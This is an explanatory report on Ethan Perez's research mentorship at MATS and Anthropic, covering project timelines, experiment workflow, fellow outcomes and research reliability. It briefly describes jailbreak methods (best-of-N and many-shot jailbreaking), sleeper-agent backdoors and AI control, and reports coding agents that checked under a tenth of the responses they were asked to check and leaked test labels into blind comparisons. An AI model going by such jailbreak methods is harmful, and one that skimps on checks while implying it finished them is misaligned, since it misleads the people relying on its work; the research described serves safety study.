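# Fast research papers in Ethan Perez's mentorship stream

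## What is the practice, and do the papers take only weeks?

Ethan Perez is an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. His team works on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers, and on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist attempts to misuse them. Perez also supervises people who are new to the field. Their projects consist of many quick experiments on large language models and usually end in a paper on arXiv, a public server where researchers post preprints (papers made public before peer review).

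The stream has a reputation for taking papers from idea to arXiv in weeks, and the usual example is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024). The publication date is easy to check because arXiv records the date and time of every version of a paper. There is no equivalent record of when a project began. One person might count from the first conversation about an idea and another from the day a programme assigns the work, and these dates can be months apart.

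### The two programmes

Newcomers reach Perez by two routes. The older is MATS, a nonprofit fellowship that connects new researchers with established mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, according to MATS's *John Hughes* profile, and a year later MATS counted about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors and the fellows they supervise. Perez belongs to the Anthropic stream. MATS's *Anthropic* page lists him as one of eleven mentors from the company, who share a single application and often supervise projects together. A fellow therefore applies to the whole group and may work mostly with someone other than Perez.

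Anthropic runs its own version, the Anthropic Fellows Program. It announced the program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with project selection in March 2025, after completing about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. Anthropic reported in its 2026 call for applications that more than 200 fellows had since taken part. The company does not require a doctorate or earlier publications, and it has taken fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. The program provides mentorship and about $15,000 a month for computing, which matters a good deal because the work consists of running experiments.

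### How a project starts

Work in the Anthropic stream begins with a pitch session, where mentors present project ideas and fellows may present their own. The fellows then try ideas out for about a week. Researchers in this circle call this de-risking, which means running the quickest experiment that shows whether an idea is worth a full project. The fellows then submit their preferences, and MATS assigns projects from the second week. Whoever pitched an idea becomes its primary mentor, and other supervisors can join as co-mentors. According to MATS, the mentors want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Anthropic's own programme starts similarly, with mentors pitching ideas and fellows choosing a project and shaping it with them.

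Part of the reputation surely comes from this opening. Within days of first hearing about an idea, a fellow can have a rough demonstration or find that the idea doesn't work. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) describes an even faster turnaround as the mark of a very good collaborator, who discusses an idea with him one day and tells him the next whether it worked.

The first week produces a decision about what to work on. That is enough time to learn whether an idea is workable but rather little to learn whether it is important, so the mentors largely make that judgement. Perez writes that he often sets the direction for junior collaborators and weighs their execution more heavily than their choice of problem. A newcomer can start fast partly because someone experienced spent time before the project began learning which problems are important.

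### What the recorded durations add up to

The figures on how long things take come from Perez and from the two programmes.

| Stage or programme | Length | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| De-risking in the Anthropic stream | about 1 week | MATS |
| Writing a paper for arXiv, with further experiments | 2 to 4 weeks or more | Perez |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 4 weeks of remote training, 8 weeks of research, 4-month extension | MATS |
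| MATS, summer 2024 | 10 weeks of research | MATS |
| MATS at present | 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months | MATS |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2025 pilot | 6 months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Fellows Program at present | 4 months | Anthropic |

De-risking and writing are only stages of a project. Perez says writing takes two to four weeks, with first-time authors at the long end, and a team may already have its main results when it starts. Writing takes that long partly because, while drafting, a team finds that it lacks the experiments to make its point clearly and has to go back and run them. Perez says the execution phase, which comes before writing, takes the "vast majority of the time on a project", but he gives no number for it.

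Perez's own figures suggest that a project takes about three to five months. De-risking takes one week and writing takes two to four, which makes three to five weeks together. If execution takes three quarters of the project, a modest reading of "vast majority", the whole project lasts 12 to 20 weeks. If execution takes only half, the project lasts 6 to 10 weeks. These estimates are rough, since people go on experimenting while they write and the writing can take more than four weeks, but a total much below six weeks is hard to reconcile with Perez's figures.

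In principle, the MATS calendar allows for something quicker. After one week of de-risking and two to four weeks of writing, the present 12-week programme leaves seven to nine weeks for the main experiments. The 10-week research phase of 2024 left five to seven. A well-prepared team could finish a preprint within either schedule. But according to MATS, the stream's fellows often need more time than that, and keep their mentors and get further funding until the project is finished. The usual result is a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. For those fellows, the work continues after the 12 weeks. A fellow who stays for the optional extension spends roughly nine to fifteen months in the programme altogether, but one paper may need far less time, because a fellow can finish one project during the extension and begin another.

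Anthropic has shortened its programme from six months to four, but this is weak evidence that papers now take less time, because the goal has also loosened. In the pilot, Anthropic wanted every fellow to produce a first-authored or joint first-authored paper by the end. It now aims for fellows to produce "public outputs, like a paper". The programme may be shorter because projects have sped up or because Anthropic asks for less finished work. Even the shorter version gives a fellow about 17 weeks.

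Perez offers his standards for speed as something to aim at, and he thinks most people need 6 to 18 months of practice before they do well on them. He recalls being bad at implementing ideas quickly about six months into doing research. A fellow on a first project, in a programme of three or four months, will mostly be working below the pace the stream is known for.

Trying out an idea takes weeks, and so does turning results into a preprint. An experienced team may occasionally finish a whole project in weeks. A newcomer's first paper probably takes months, counted from the pitch.

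### Best-of-N Jailbreaking as the test case

A single well-documented project could still show that a paper can be completed from start to finish in weeks, and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* is the obvious candidate. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its safeguards should refuse. In that paper, Hughes and colleagues found that a simple automated method could jailbreak leading 2024 models through text, images and audio.

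John Hughes, Sara Price and Aengus Lynch jointly led the project. Hughes wrote the initial proposal, so the written plan here came from a mentee. Price led development of the software for running audio and vision models and ran many of the experiments on them, while Lynch led the work on text. Henry Sleight gave management support and advice. Perez advised the project during its first half and commented on the paper. Although people most readily associate this paper with Perez's mentorship, Mrinank Sharma, also at Anthropic, was the main supervisor for the second half, when the results presumably became a paper. Sharma also contributed a good deal to the writing.

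This was an experienced group, not beginners who had met at a pitch session. Hughes had been a machine learning engineer at the speech-recognition company Speechmatics before he joined MATS in summer 2023, with Perez as his mentor. There he worked on a paper about AI safety through debate, which won a best paper award at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2024. MATS says he worked on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* after the fellowship, as a contractor with Anthropic. According to MATS's *Sara Price* profile, Price had worked in machine learning since 2016 and moved into alignment at the start of 2024 while taking part in the fellowship. MATS credits Price and Lynch as its fellows on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*.

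Six of the ten authors, including Hughes and Perez, had already worked together on a paper about image jailbreaks, which came out in July 2024. Anthropic supplied computing credits and funding for the three leaders, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for more computing. The data company SurgeAI organised recordings of human voices. If the project did go quickly, it had a team, a supervisor and a budget that a new fellow does not have in the first week.

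Hughes and colleagues posted the preprint on 4 December 2024, after warning other AI developers of the weakness through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They posted a revision on 19 December, but the file grew by only three kilobytes out of about twelve thousand, so the changes were probably small. The peer-reviewed version came out about a year after the preprint at NeurIPS 2025, another of the field's main conferences. It added an eleventh author, Arushi Somani, and extended the paper's claim to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Some of the research behind the final paper therefore seems to have happened after the date people use when they call the project fast.

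Neither the paper nor MATS's profiles of Hughes and Price give a start date for the project, and it is unclear what would count as the start. The authors write that they discovered the method while red-teaming audio models, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses, and they report numerous experiments in that work that did not succeed. Counting from the discovery gives a shorter project than counting from the first audio experiment, and both counts would be defensible.

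Hughes and colleagues list 17 September 2024 as the date they consulted OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, eleven weeks before they posted the preprint. If one of them looked up the report for this project, the work took at least that long. But the date is only modest evidence, because researchers often copy references from one paper to the next, and another entry in the same list still has an unfilled placeholder for its access date. The list also includes a preprint from November 2024, so they were still changing the text in the last weeks before posting. Price moved into alignment at the start of 2024 and so could have worked on the paper for at most about eleven months. Hughes could have started earlier, having worked with Perez since summer 2023.

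There is therefore no public record of how long *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the best-known case, took. Either eleven weeks or nine months would fit what the authors have made public, so the paper does not prove that an idea in this stream gets to arXiv in weeks.

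## How does a project get from an idea to a paper?

Perez wants experiments to be quick because it is hard to predict which research ideas will work. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he writes that the first success may be the fifth or twentieth idea on the list, so it helps to get through the list fast. He takes the principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt's *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) advises researchers to start with the task that will teach them most per hour, which is often not the easiest or shortest.

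Suppose a project needs a dataset that takes ten working days to build, and depends on a hunch that can be tested in one day, with an even chance that the test refutes it. Building the dataset first always leads to eleven days of work, while testing the hunch first takes six days on average, because half the time the dataset isn't needed. Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. This is one person's recollection, and he credits other changes too, but four months is close to what Perez's figures imply for his own stream.

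With language models, the quickest test of an idea may be a single message to a chatbot. Perez thinks tests like this can yield at least ten times as much information per hour as going straight to a large training run.

His criteria for a strong collaborator follow from this. He gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly (45% for implementation speed and 25% for the ability to make things work). Driving the project's direction gets 20%, clear communication 5%, and everything else, such as being a good teammate, 5%. The weights are rough and apply to his own kind of research. He writes that a collaborator is doing very well on speed when a weekly one-hour meeting is too short to go through all the new results.

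### Choosing what to work on

Perez sometimes starts from a problem and looks for a way to make progress on it, which he calls working top-down. He also works bottom-up, following a result that looks interesting and working out along the way what it might be useful for. He gives an example in *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview. He had been paying SurgeAI for questions to test whether models express undesirable aims, such as seeking power, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the questions instead. By the end of the weekend he had a working set, and he dropped the other project that had been taking most of his time.

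Perez looks for warning signs before committing to a project. One is an experiment that takes more than a day, because the result won't be ready the next morning. Another is a month of preparation before the first experiment, though he accepts that an exceptional idea can justify it. He also writes a two-page document with the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, and sends it to people whose judgement he respects. Their most useful comment is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely.

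Quick experiments can't settle every question. *Sleeper Agents*, a paper Perez worked on, studied models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training failed to remove. Before the team settled on that design, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what would be worth demonstrating. Perez also warns that a purely bottom-up approach works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction. He tells most of them to stick to one project at a time, since just keeping up with the code, papers and meetings takes a large part of the week.

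One reader of the interview objected that picking whatever is quick and already being discussed leads to mediocre projects. The reader argued that such projects reliably produce publications, but that somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway. Perez replied that some promising research agendas have too few people working on them, and that a fast team can sometimes double the amount of good work on one. He added that anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor should not follow his approach. His method therefore makes most sense if the field is short of people who can run experiments, while the objection is strong if the field is mainly short of ideas.

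### The order in which to try an idea

When the aim is to get a model to do something, Perez has a fixed order of methods and wants a very strong reason for skipping one:

1. Chat with several models, sending 10 to 100 messages and rewriting the instructions whenever a model makes a mistake.
2. Add between one and ten good examples to the prompt by hand.
3. Find a set of labelled examples and put as many as possible into the prompt.
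4. Sample many answers to the same prompt and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of answers. Perez considers 8 acceptable and 100 great.
5. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour.
6. Use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely.

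The later methods generally take more time and computing. Reinforcement learning comes last because the experiments are slow and the code is complicated. If the scoring model has a flaw, such as a preference for long answers, reinforcement learning will teach the model to exploit it. A researcher can see the flaw beforehand, without training anything, by using best-of-N sampling to generate a hundred answers and reading the highest-scoring ones.

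### The overnight loop

Once a project is under way, Perez plans the work around overnight experiments. The researcher starts an experiment in the evening, reads the results in the morning, decides what to run next and spends the day implementing it. Perez sets a limit of about 16 hours so that a run started at six in the evening finishes by ten the next morning. He thinks longer runs are almost never worth it for experiments that a team runs often. The usual ways to shorten a run are to use a smaller model, ask for shorter answers or test on fewer examples.

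Perez recommends cutting a test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300. He suggests 300 because that was enough to show clean trends in experiments for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

*Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, by Chua and Hughes, measures precision with the standard error of a proportion, SE = √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the measured rate and N is now the number of examples. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. For a rate of 50%, the margin is about 5.7 percentage points with 300 examples and 3.1 with 1,000. Cutting the test from 1,000 examples to 300 saves 70% of the work but nearly doubles the margin.

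Most experiments compare two conditions, though, and the difference between two rates is less certain than either rate. With 300 separate examples in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 4.4. A small test can reliably detect a large effect but will often miss a small one. Chua and Hughes also warn that the formula leaves out other sources of variation, such as the wording of the prompt.

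### A week of de-risking

The following example project and its numbers are invented. A fellow suspects that language models are less likely to point out a mistake when the user seems proud of their work. In the test, the user asks the model to reword a household budget that contains an addition error.

On Monday the fellow pastes about forty budgets into a chat window. Some replies mention the error, and others correct the total without mentioning it. The fellow decides to count only explicit mentions. These seem rarer when the user adds "I'm really proud of this", but forty budgets are too few to tell.

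On Tuesday the fellow writes a short program that produces 600 faulty budgets and adds the proud sentence to half of them. A second model checks whether each of the first model's replies mentions the error. It finds that 62% do without the sentence and 51% do with it, a difference of 11 points, with a margin of error of about 8.

On Wednesday the fellow reads fifty of the replies and discovers that the marking model has been counting quiet corrections as mentions. With better marking instructions, the rates are 48% and 42%, and the gap is now within the margin of error. That night the fellow runs 1,000 budgets in each condition. The fellow also adds a third condition, in which the user mentions writing the budget on a train, to check whether any extra sentence distracts the model.

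Thursday's results are 47% for the plain budgets, 46% for the train and 40% for the proud sentence. The effect looks real but small. The fellow then adds to the prompt three examples of an assistant politely pointing out an error, and the rate for proud users rises to 90%.

On Friday the fellow writes this up in two pages. A mentor comments that a six-point effect isn't worth a paper if three examples can remove it, unless the effect is much larger in a more important setting, such as code review. The fellow ranks a different project first when preferences are due. Perez would count the week as a success, because he thinks an experiment has worked if the researcher learned something from it.

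### From the notebook to shared code

The fellow in this example would have worked in a notebook, a document where a researcher writes code in small blocks and sees each result underneath. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a January 2025 guide by Hughes and Perez, recommends notebooks for de-risking and advises against spending much effort on documentation or code review at that stage. Perez does about 75% of his work in this mode. He used a notebook of about 50 lines to test the idea behind many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying.

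A project moves into extended project mode once quick experiments have shown that the idea works and the next stage needs a lot of computing or several collaborators. At that stage, a single bug can force a team to rerun days or weeks of experiments, so the team moves its code out of notebooks and into organised programs, tests it and has colleagues review the important parts. It also saves every model response so it can stop a run and resume it later. A project that needs heavy infrastructure from the outset may start in this mode.

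Hughes and Perez say that researchers often find bugs just by doing the rewrite. Notebooks are prone to bugs because a researcher can run the cells out of order and get a result that running the code from top to bottom wouldn't reproduce. But researchers only rewrite the code for successful ideas, so if a bug makes a good idea look bad in the first week, there is a fair chance nobody ever finds it.

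Even in extended project mode, teams often approve their own notebooks and experiment scripts and save careful review for the core code that many experiments depend on.

Shared code reduces the work of starting a project. For the seventh MATS cohort, mentors from Anthropic and their collaborators set up two public code repositories. One, safety-tooling, handles routine jobs such as sending thousands of requests to different models or starting a fine-tuning run. The other, safety-examples, is a template with worked examples, which many of Perez's fellows copied at the start of a project. Hughes and Perez think the lack of standard templates slows newcomers down a lot, and a fellow with one week to test an idea has little time for setup.

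### Updates, meetings and the paper

Perez asks junior collaborators to post an update after every full day of work, covering what they did, what they will do next and what is holding them up. He may take one to seven days to reply, so he wants each message to contain all the context. If a detail is missing, he may be unable to interpret the result, and he might not see the clarification for another 12 hours.

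Fellows and mentors mainly talk at a weekly meeting. Perez expects fellows to bring slides with their results and a ranked list of next steps, because a mentor who knows less about the details finds it easier to judge a list than to come up with one. According to MATS, the fellows on some projects also meet daily without their mentors, and the primary mentor makes the main decisions on a project's milestones.

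The slides are also a way to check the work. Chua and Hughes want them to include the exact prompt and error bars, so people in the meeting can criticise the experiment and not just its conclusion. They also suggest slides on simple explanations that would invalidate the result. Chua, who worked under a different mentor, at first spent one or two days preparing slides and later about half a day. That is a lot of time in a fast project, but preparing them helped him notice where he had too few samples or no control condition.

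Teams start working on the write-up before the writing stage. Chua and Hughes advise presenting the paper's intended story at weekly meetings and revising it as results come in. In the projects Hughes and Perez describe, teams keep a shared table of experiments, with a page of figures and rough notes for each, and use it when they draft the paper. They keep the scripts for each experiment in a dated folder, which helps if a peer reviewer asks for a new version of a result months later.

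The choice of plot can affect the main finding. Perez recommends logarithmic axes for many results on language models, partly because they reveal power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* team first plotted the attack's success rate directly and saw no power law. According to *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, it appeared only when they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate against computing effort, with both axes logarithmic.

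### What coding agents have changed

Perez designed this method for people who wrote most of their own code. By January 2025, Hughes and Perez considered coding assistants essential, but they described Devin, an agent meant to complete programming tasks by itself, as promising but unreliable. It had got stuck on the wrong version of Python.

A year later, agents could do much of the de-risking. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who used to test a new question by putting something together himself or asking a student to run a short experiment. He now gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer with almost no human effort and a few days of computing.

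The overnight loop matters less when an agent can write the next experiment within minutes. One MATS fellow from another stream in early 2026 ran experiments overnight at first, then realised that 32 processors for half an hour cost about the same as two for eight hours, since both come to 16 processor-hours. With the programme paying for computing, the fellow switched to the short runs and made much faster progress.

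Checking the agents' work did not speed up as much. The same fellow could supervise two agents working on separate experiments, but tried four at once and found critical logical flaws in all four. Some of the agents' mistakes would be easy to miss in a summary. When the fellow asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, Claude often put the name of the behaviour under test in the file name, where the reviewer could read it. When asked to check a long list of responses, it often looked at fewer than a tenth of them. This is one person's experience with early 2026 models, and newer ones may do better. But the limit of two agents came from how much the fellow could keep in mind, which a better model only partly fixes.

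Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that carrying out experiments is no longer the main bottleneck in alignment research, and that the harder part is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which matter. If that is right, Perez's 45 points for implementation speed look dated, at least if they reward writing code quickly. Africa's argument would also weaken Perez's reply to the critic of his project choices. That reply relied on a shortage of people to carry out existing agendas.

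Agents have since taken over some of the direction-setting too. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project done partly within the Anthropic Fellows Program, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next. The agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had also found ways to make models less deceptive. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

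In both cases, people had already chosen the problem and a way to score progress on it. The agents could then do much of what Perez asks of a fellow between weekly meetings, including choosing the next experiment. In the invented example, the fellow would still have had to notice that the marking model was counting the wrong thing, and the mentor would still have had to judge that the effect was too small to matter. With agents running the experiments, whether fellows in this stream can work as fast as MATS asks probably now depends on how many experiments they can check.

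## What do the mentees gain in papers and careers?

Most people who go through the Anthropic Fellows Program or MATS publish something, and many then find work in AI safety. The available rates cover everyone in each programme, including people who did quite different research with other mentors, and there are no public figures for Perez's fellows alone. MATS writes that people in the Anthropic stream "often end up in long-term homes for safety research", such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, but it doesn't give a rate.

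### Results from the Anthropic Fellows Program

On 11 December 2025 Anthropic announced that 80% of its first cohort of fellows had published their work as papers and 40% had joined the company full-time, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic reported that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows so far, or at least 130 people, had published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of the fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work on AI safety.

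These figures don't show that fellows have become less productive. The earlier figure counts papers, while the later one counts "published work", and Anthropic's examples include Petri, a software tool for testing models. The later standard is therefore easier to meet, but recent fellows have also had less time to publish. Suppose that 50 of 200 fellows were still mid-project and had published nothing. The 130 who had published would then be 87% of the remaining 150, a higher rate than in the first cohort. Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows were still mid-project.

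The hiring figures have a similar problem. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 call for applications that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts "received a full-time offer", which would include anyone who turned the offer down. The first cohort was also small. If it had the 10 to 15 fellows Anthropic planned for, one fellow's decision about a job would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, which is more than the drop from 40% to 35%.

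The January call also gave the 80% publication rate for "our previous cohorts", but another version of the text, in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing, gives it for "one of our earlier cohorts". So the figure probably describes a single early cohort.

Anthropic looks for fellows interested in a permanent job there, and it tells applicants that strong performance may indicate a good fit. The fellowship is in effect a four-month job trial. The share who join depends on how good the fellows are and how many people Anthropic wants to hire.

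### Results from MATS

MATS has published outcomes for longer. In spring 2024, 36 scholars stayed for a four-month extension after the main programme. MATS found that about 75% of them published something, such as a paper, a blog post or code. It also reports that 57% had work that passed peer review, but in one place this means 57% of those who published (about 15 people) and in another it means 57% of all 36 scholars (about 20).

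The career results were less encouraging. Of the 18 scholars who answered a follow-up about five months later, six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a PhD and three had no paid work. Most of the cohort had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did.

MATS's May 2026 analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, gives a more recent count of fellows with at least one publication after the programme, with those who took the extension listed separately.

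| MATS cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sixth (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Seventh (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Across these four cohorts, 75% of the fellows who took the extension had published, compared with 59% of those who didn't. The extra months probably help a lot, because scholars in the 2024 extension said they had been far from publishable results after the ten-week main programme. But applicants for that extension needed their mentor's endorsement and a strong research plan, so the people with the most promising projects also got more time.

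In the ninth cohort, which ran in early 2026, only 12 of 87 fellows had published by May. They had had about six months at most, compared with about two years for the sixth cohort, so publication rates are hard to interpret without the date of the count.

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. These alumni had at least a year to find a position, compared with five months for the scholars in the 2024 follow-up.

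### How a paper helps a newcomer get hired

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of MATS scholars considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. A paper helps most directly if the fellow is first or joint first author, because in machine learning that position normally goes to the people who did most of the work. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez suggests that collaborators with at least two such papers can work more independently than his usual rules for junior people allow.

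The project also gives a fellow someone who can write a reference after seeing their work every week for months. One fellow from another stream in early 2026 advised against applying for jobs during the main programme, because a good paper and a mentor's recommendation would help more than applying through a company's website. MATS (2026) also found that references from AI safety organisations were the kind most strongly associated with selection for its own fellowship.

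In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni about what the programme had done for them. Of those who named a specific benefit, 32 chose better research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three all concern how visible a person is to employers, and together they were chosen more than twice as often as skill.

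These advantages build on each other. In the eighth and ninth MATS cohorts, the score reviewers gave an applicant's earlier publications was the best single predictor of whether that person would publish again. A fellow who publishes a paper is therefore better placed for the next application. Perez says skill also builds on itself, because people who run many experiments get better at choosing which one to run next.

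### Sara Price's route from fellow to mentor

Sara Price took about two years to go from MATS fellow to mentor. In MATS's report on the spring 2024 extension, she called the extension the most valuable part of MATS because it gave her more time to explore independently and to work with people from other streams. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which she co-led, came out in December 2024.

By January 2026 Anthropic was listing Price as a potential mentor for its own fellows, alongside Perez. She now leads Alignment Training at the company, according to MATS, and mentors in the Anthropic stream. Several Anthropic researchers had worked directly with her for months on the paper, so they knew much more about her than an employer learns from an interview.

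MATS collected its follow-up data on the 2024 extension in early December 2024, just as her paper appeared, so the data could not include what she did next. Timing may partly explain the finding that nobody had clearly reached a frontier lab as planned.

Price also came to MATS with about eight years of experience in machine learning. She might well have entered the field without MATS, so we can't tell from her career alone how much the programme added.

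### Would they have succeeded anyway?

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18. In summer 2022, the programme accepted a third of its applicants. People selected this strictly are likely to do well elsewhere too, so a high publication rate doesn't show that the mentoring caused the publications.

Alumni give MATS some credit for their publications. In 2024 MATS published a survey of 72 people from its first four programmes, 68% of whom had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common form was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, so "published" is a much looser standard here than a conference paper. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim, and 54% of the alumni didn't answer. The 2025 survey has the same weakness, and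 MATS warns that it over-represents engaged and successful alumni.

A comparison with people who only just missed a place would be much more informative. For summer 2026 MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. It could follow them and the lowest-ranked people it admitted for two years, counting papers and jobs the same way for both groups. If 60% of those admitted published and 50% of those on the waiting list did, MATS would have raised the publication rate by about ten percentage points, and most of the success would be due to who applies. If only 15% of the waiting list published, most of the success would be due to the programme.

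This comparison works only if the two groups started out similar, and there is some reason to think they would have. MATS found that everything in an application, taken together, explains at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on its coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. So admission near the cut-off seems to depend quite heavily on luck.

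One cohort would still be too small to give a clear answer. With 63 people in each group and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, and three cohorts would reduce it to about 10. Some people on the waiting list would also get a place later or join another programme, such as Anthropic's, so the study would measure what MATS adds over an applicant's next-best option. That is arguably what applicants most want to know.

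Neither programme has published such a comparison, and even a good one would not isolate Perez's contribution. To do that, MATS would have to compare his fellows with equally promising fellows in other streams. Two such groups would be hard to find because mentors rank their own applicants.

### The hours and the risk of burnout

Perez tells newcomers that hard work helps a lot in this kind of research, where running many experiments can matter more than being clever or knowledgeable. He says that only productive hours count, and that making current hours more productive is often easier than adding more. He also thinks working sustainably is very important, because many researchers burn out. He writes that he and others built up to longer hours over months or years, and only when it felt comfortable.

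A fellow in a programme of three or four months can't build up that slowly. They have a paper to finish and a mentor to impress, and their next job may depend on both. Anthropic asks its fellows for 40 hours a week. MATS fellows disagree about how much they work. One who attended in early 2026 wrote that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays and probably another 2 to 8 hours at the weekend. The fellow added a correction after asking others, most of whom disagreed and said this fellow had worked longer than average.

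A survey after the winter 2023–24 programme also suggests more moderate habits. Of 56 scholars, 44 thought their work-life balance was about right, eight thought they had worked too much, and four thought they had worked too little. Probably only a minority choose to work very long hours, but none of this evidence is specific to Perez's fellows, whose mentors ask for a lot of experiments.

Fellows also give up whatever they would otherwise have been doing, though Anthropic's pay of $3,850 a week in 2026 makes this fairly easy to afford. MATS offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals. In the 2024 survey, one former machine learning engineer thought they would have learned more engineering in their old job, because the problems there were technically harder than the faster-paced work at MATS. Another respondent felt out of place in the field afterward.

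The strain can continue after the fellowship. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay from summer 2026, cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Of these, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer such a survey, and many respondents worked outside AI safety, so the results don't show how common these problems are among former fellows.

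The essay also argues that the field tracks how many people enter it much more carefully than what happens to them afterwards. A fellow who joins Anthropic, burns out and leaves after six months would still count towards the 35% who joined.

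## Does speed make the research less reliable?

Early in a project, Perez's fellows skip code review and much of the background reading to save time, and they try many ideas in the hope that one works. Any of these habits could lead to a wrong result in a paper, and a short project leaves less time to catch it.

### Bugs in quick code

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez asks collaborators to favour speed over code quality unless poor code is significantly slowing the project. That rule deals with bugs that crash a program or force a rerun. It does little about bugs that produce believable but wrong results, because those don't slow the project down.

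A commenter on the workflow guide by Hughes and Perez listed common mistakes, many of which would let a program finish normally but produce a misleading result. For instance, some public datasets are not in random order, so a researcher who tests on the first 300 examples may be testing mostly one kind of question. Another mistake is to fine-tune a model on too few examples and conclude that the idea doesn't work. The commenter recommends using at least 1,000 before giving up.

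The usual defense of working fast is that code gets reviewed later, when the experiments get expensive. Hughes and Perez say that code review has caught many bugs in their projects, which supports reviewing code but also suggests that the early code had many bugs. They want a script to give nearly the same result when it is run again, and they suggest saving the exact code version with each experiment. These practices protect a paper well if the team reruns its early results with reviewed code, but less so if a figure comes from an analysis notebook that nobody else has read. There seems to be no public count of errors in the stream's papers, so we can only guess how often errors get through.

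### Thin reading

Perez calls reading papers "generally not very important" compared with running experiments. He usually reads only the title, abstract and first figure of a loosely related paper. He considers reading more important at the start of a project, when a closely related paper appears midway, and in areas with a lot of relevant earlier work, such as adversarial robustness. He advises reading directly related papers from start to finish.

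The exceptions are sensible, but they only cover work on the same topic, so they wouldn't lead a fellow to what psychologists or statisticians have learned about designing experiments. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, complains in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that some people in his field ignore the lessons of the past. In the same article, Sören Mindermann, scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, wishes machine learning researchers had more training in rigorous experiment design. Perez's alternative to reading is to ask colleagues what others have already done. That works well for finding earlier papers, but less well if the colleagues have the same gaps in their training.

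### Choosing the winner after many tries

The more ideas a team tries, the more likely it is that one of them succeeds by luck. Suppose a fellow tests 20 ideas that all have no effect, and counts a result as real if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The chance that at least one idea passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the fellow writes up only the idea that passed, readers see a single successful test and have no reason to doubt it.

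Speed is most likely to make a result unreliable when the paper claims a small difference between two rates. The risk is lower when the aim is to find out whether a model can do something at all, because one clear success answers that question, however many attempts failed first.

The fellow can reduce this risk by running the winning idea again on new examples, with the same analysis. An idea with no effect passes both rounds only 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of the 20 passes both falls to about 5%. On average only one of them passes the first round, so the second round adds roughly one experiment to the original 20, which a fast team can run overnight.

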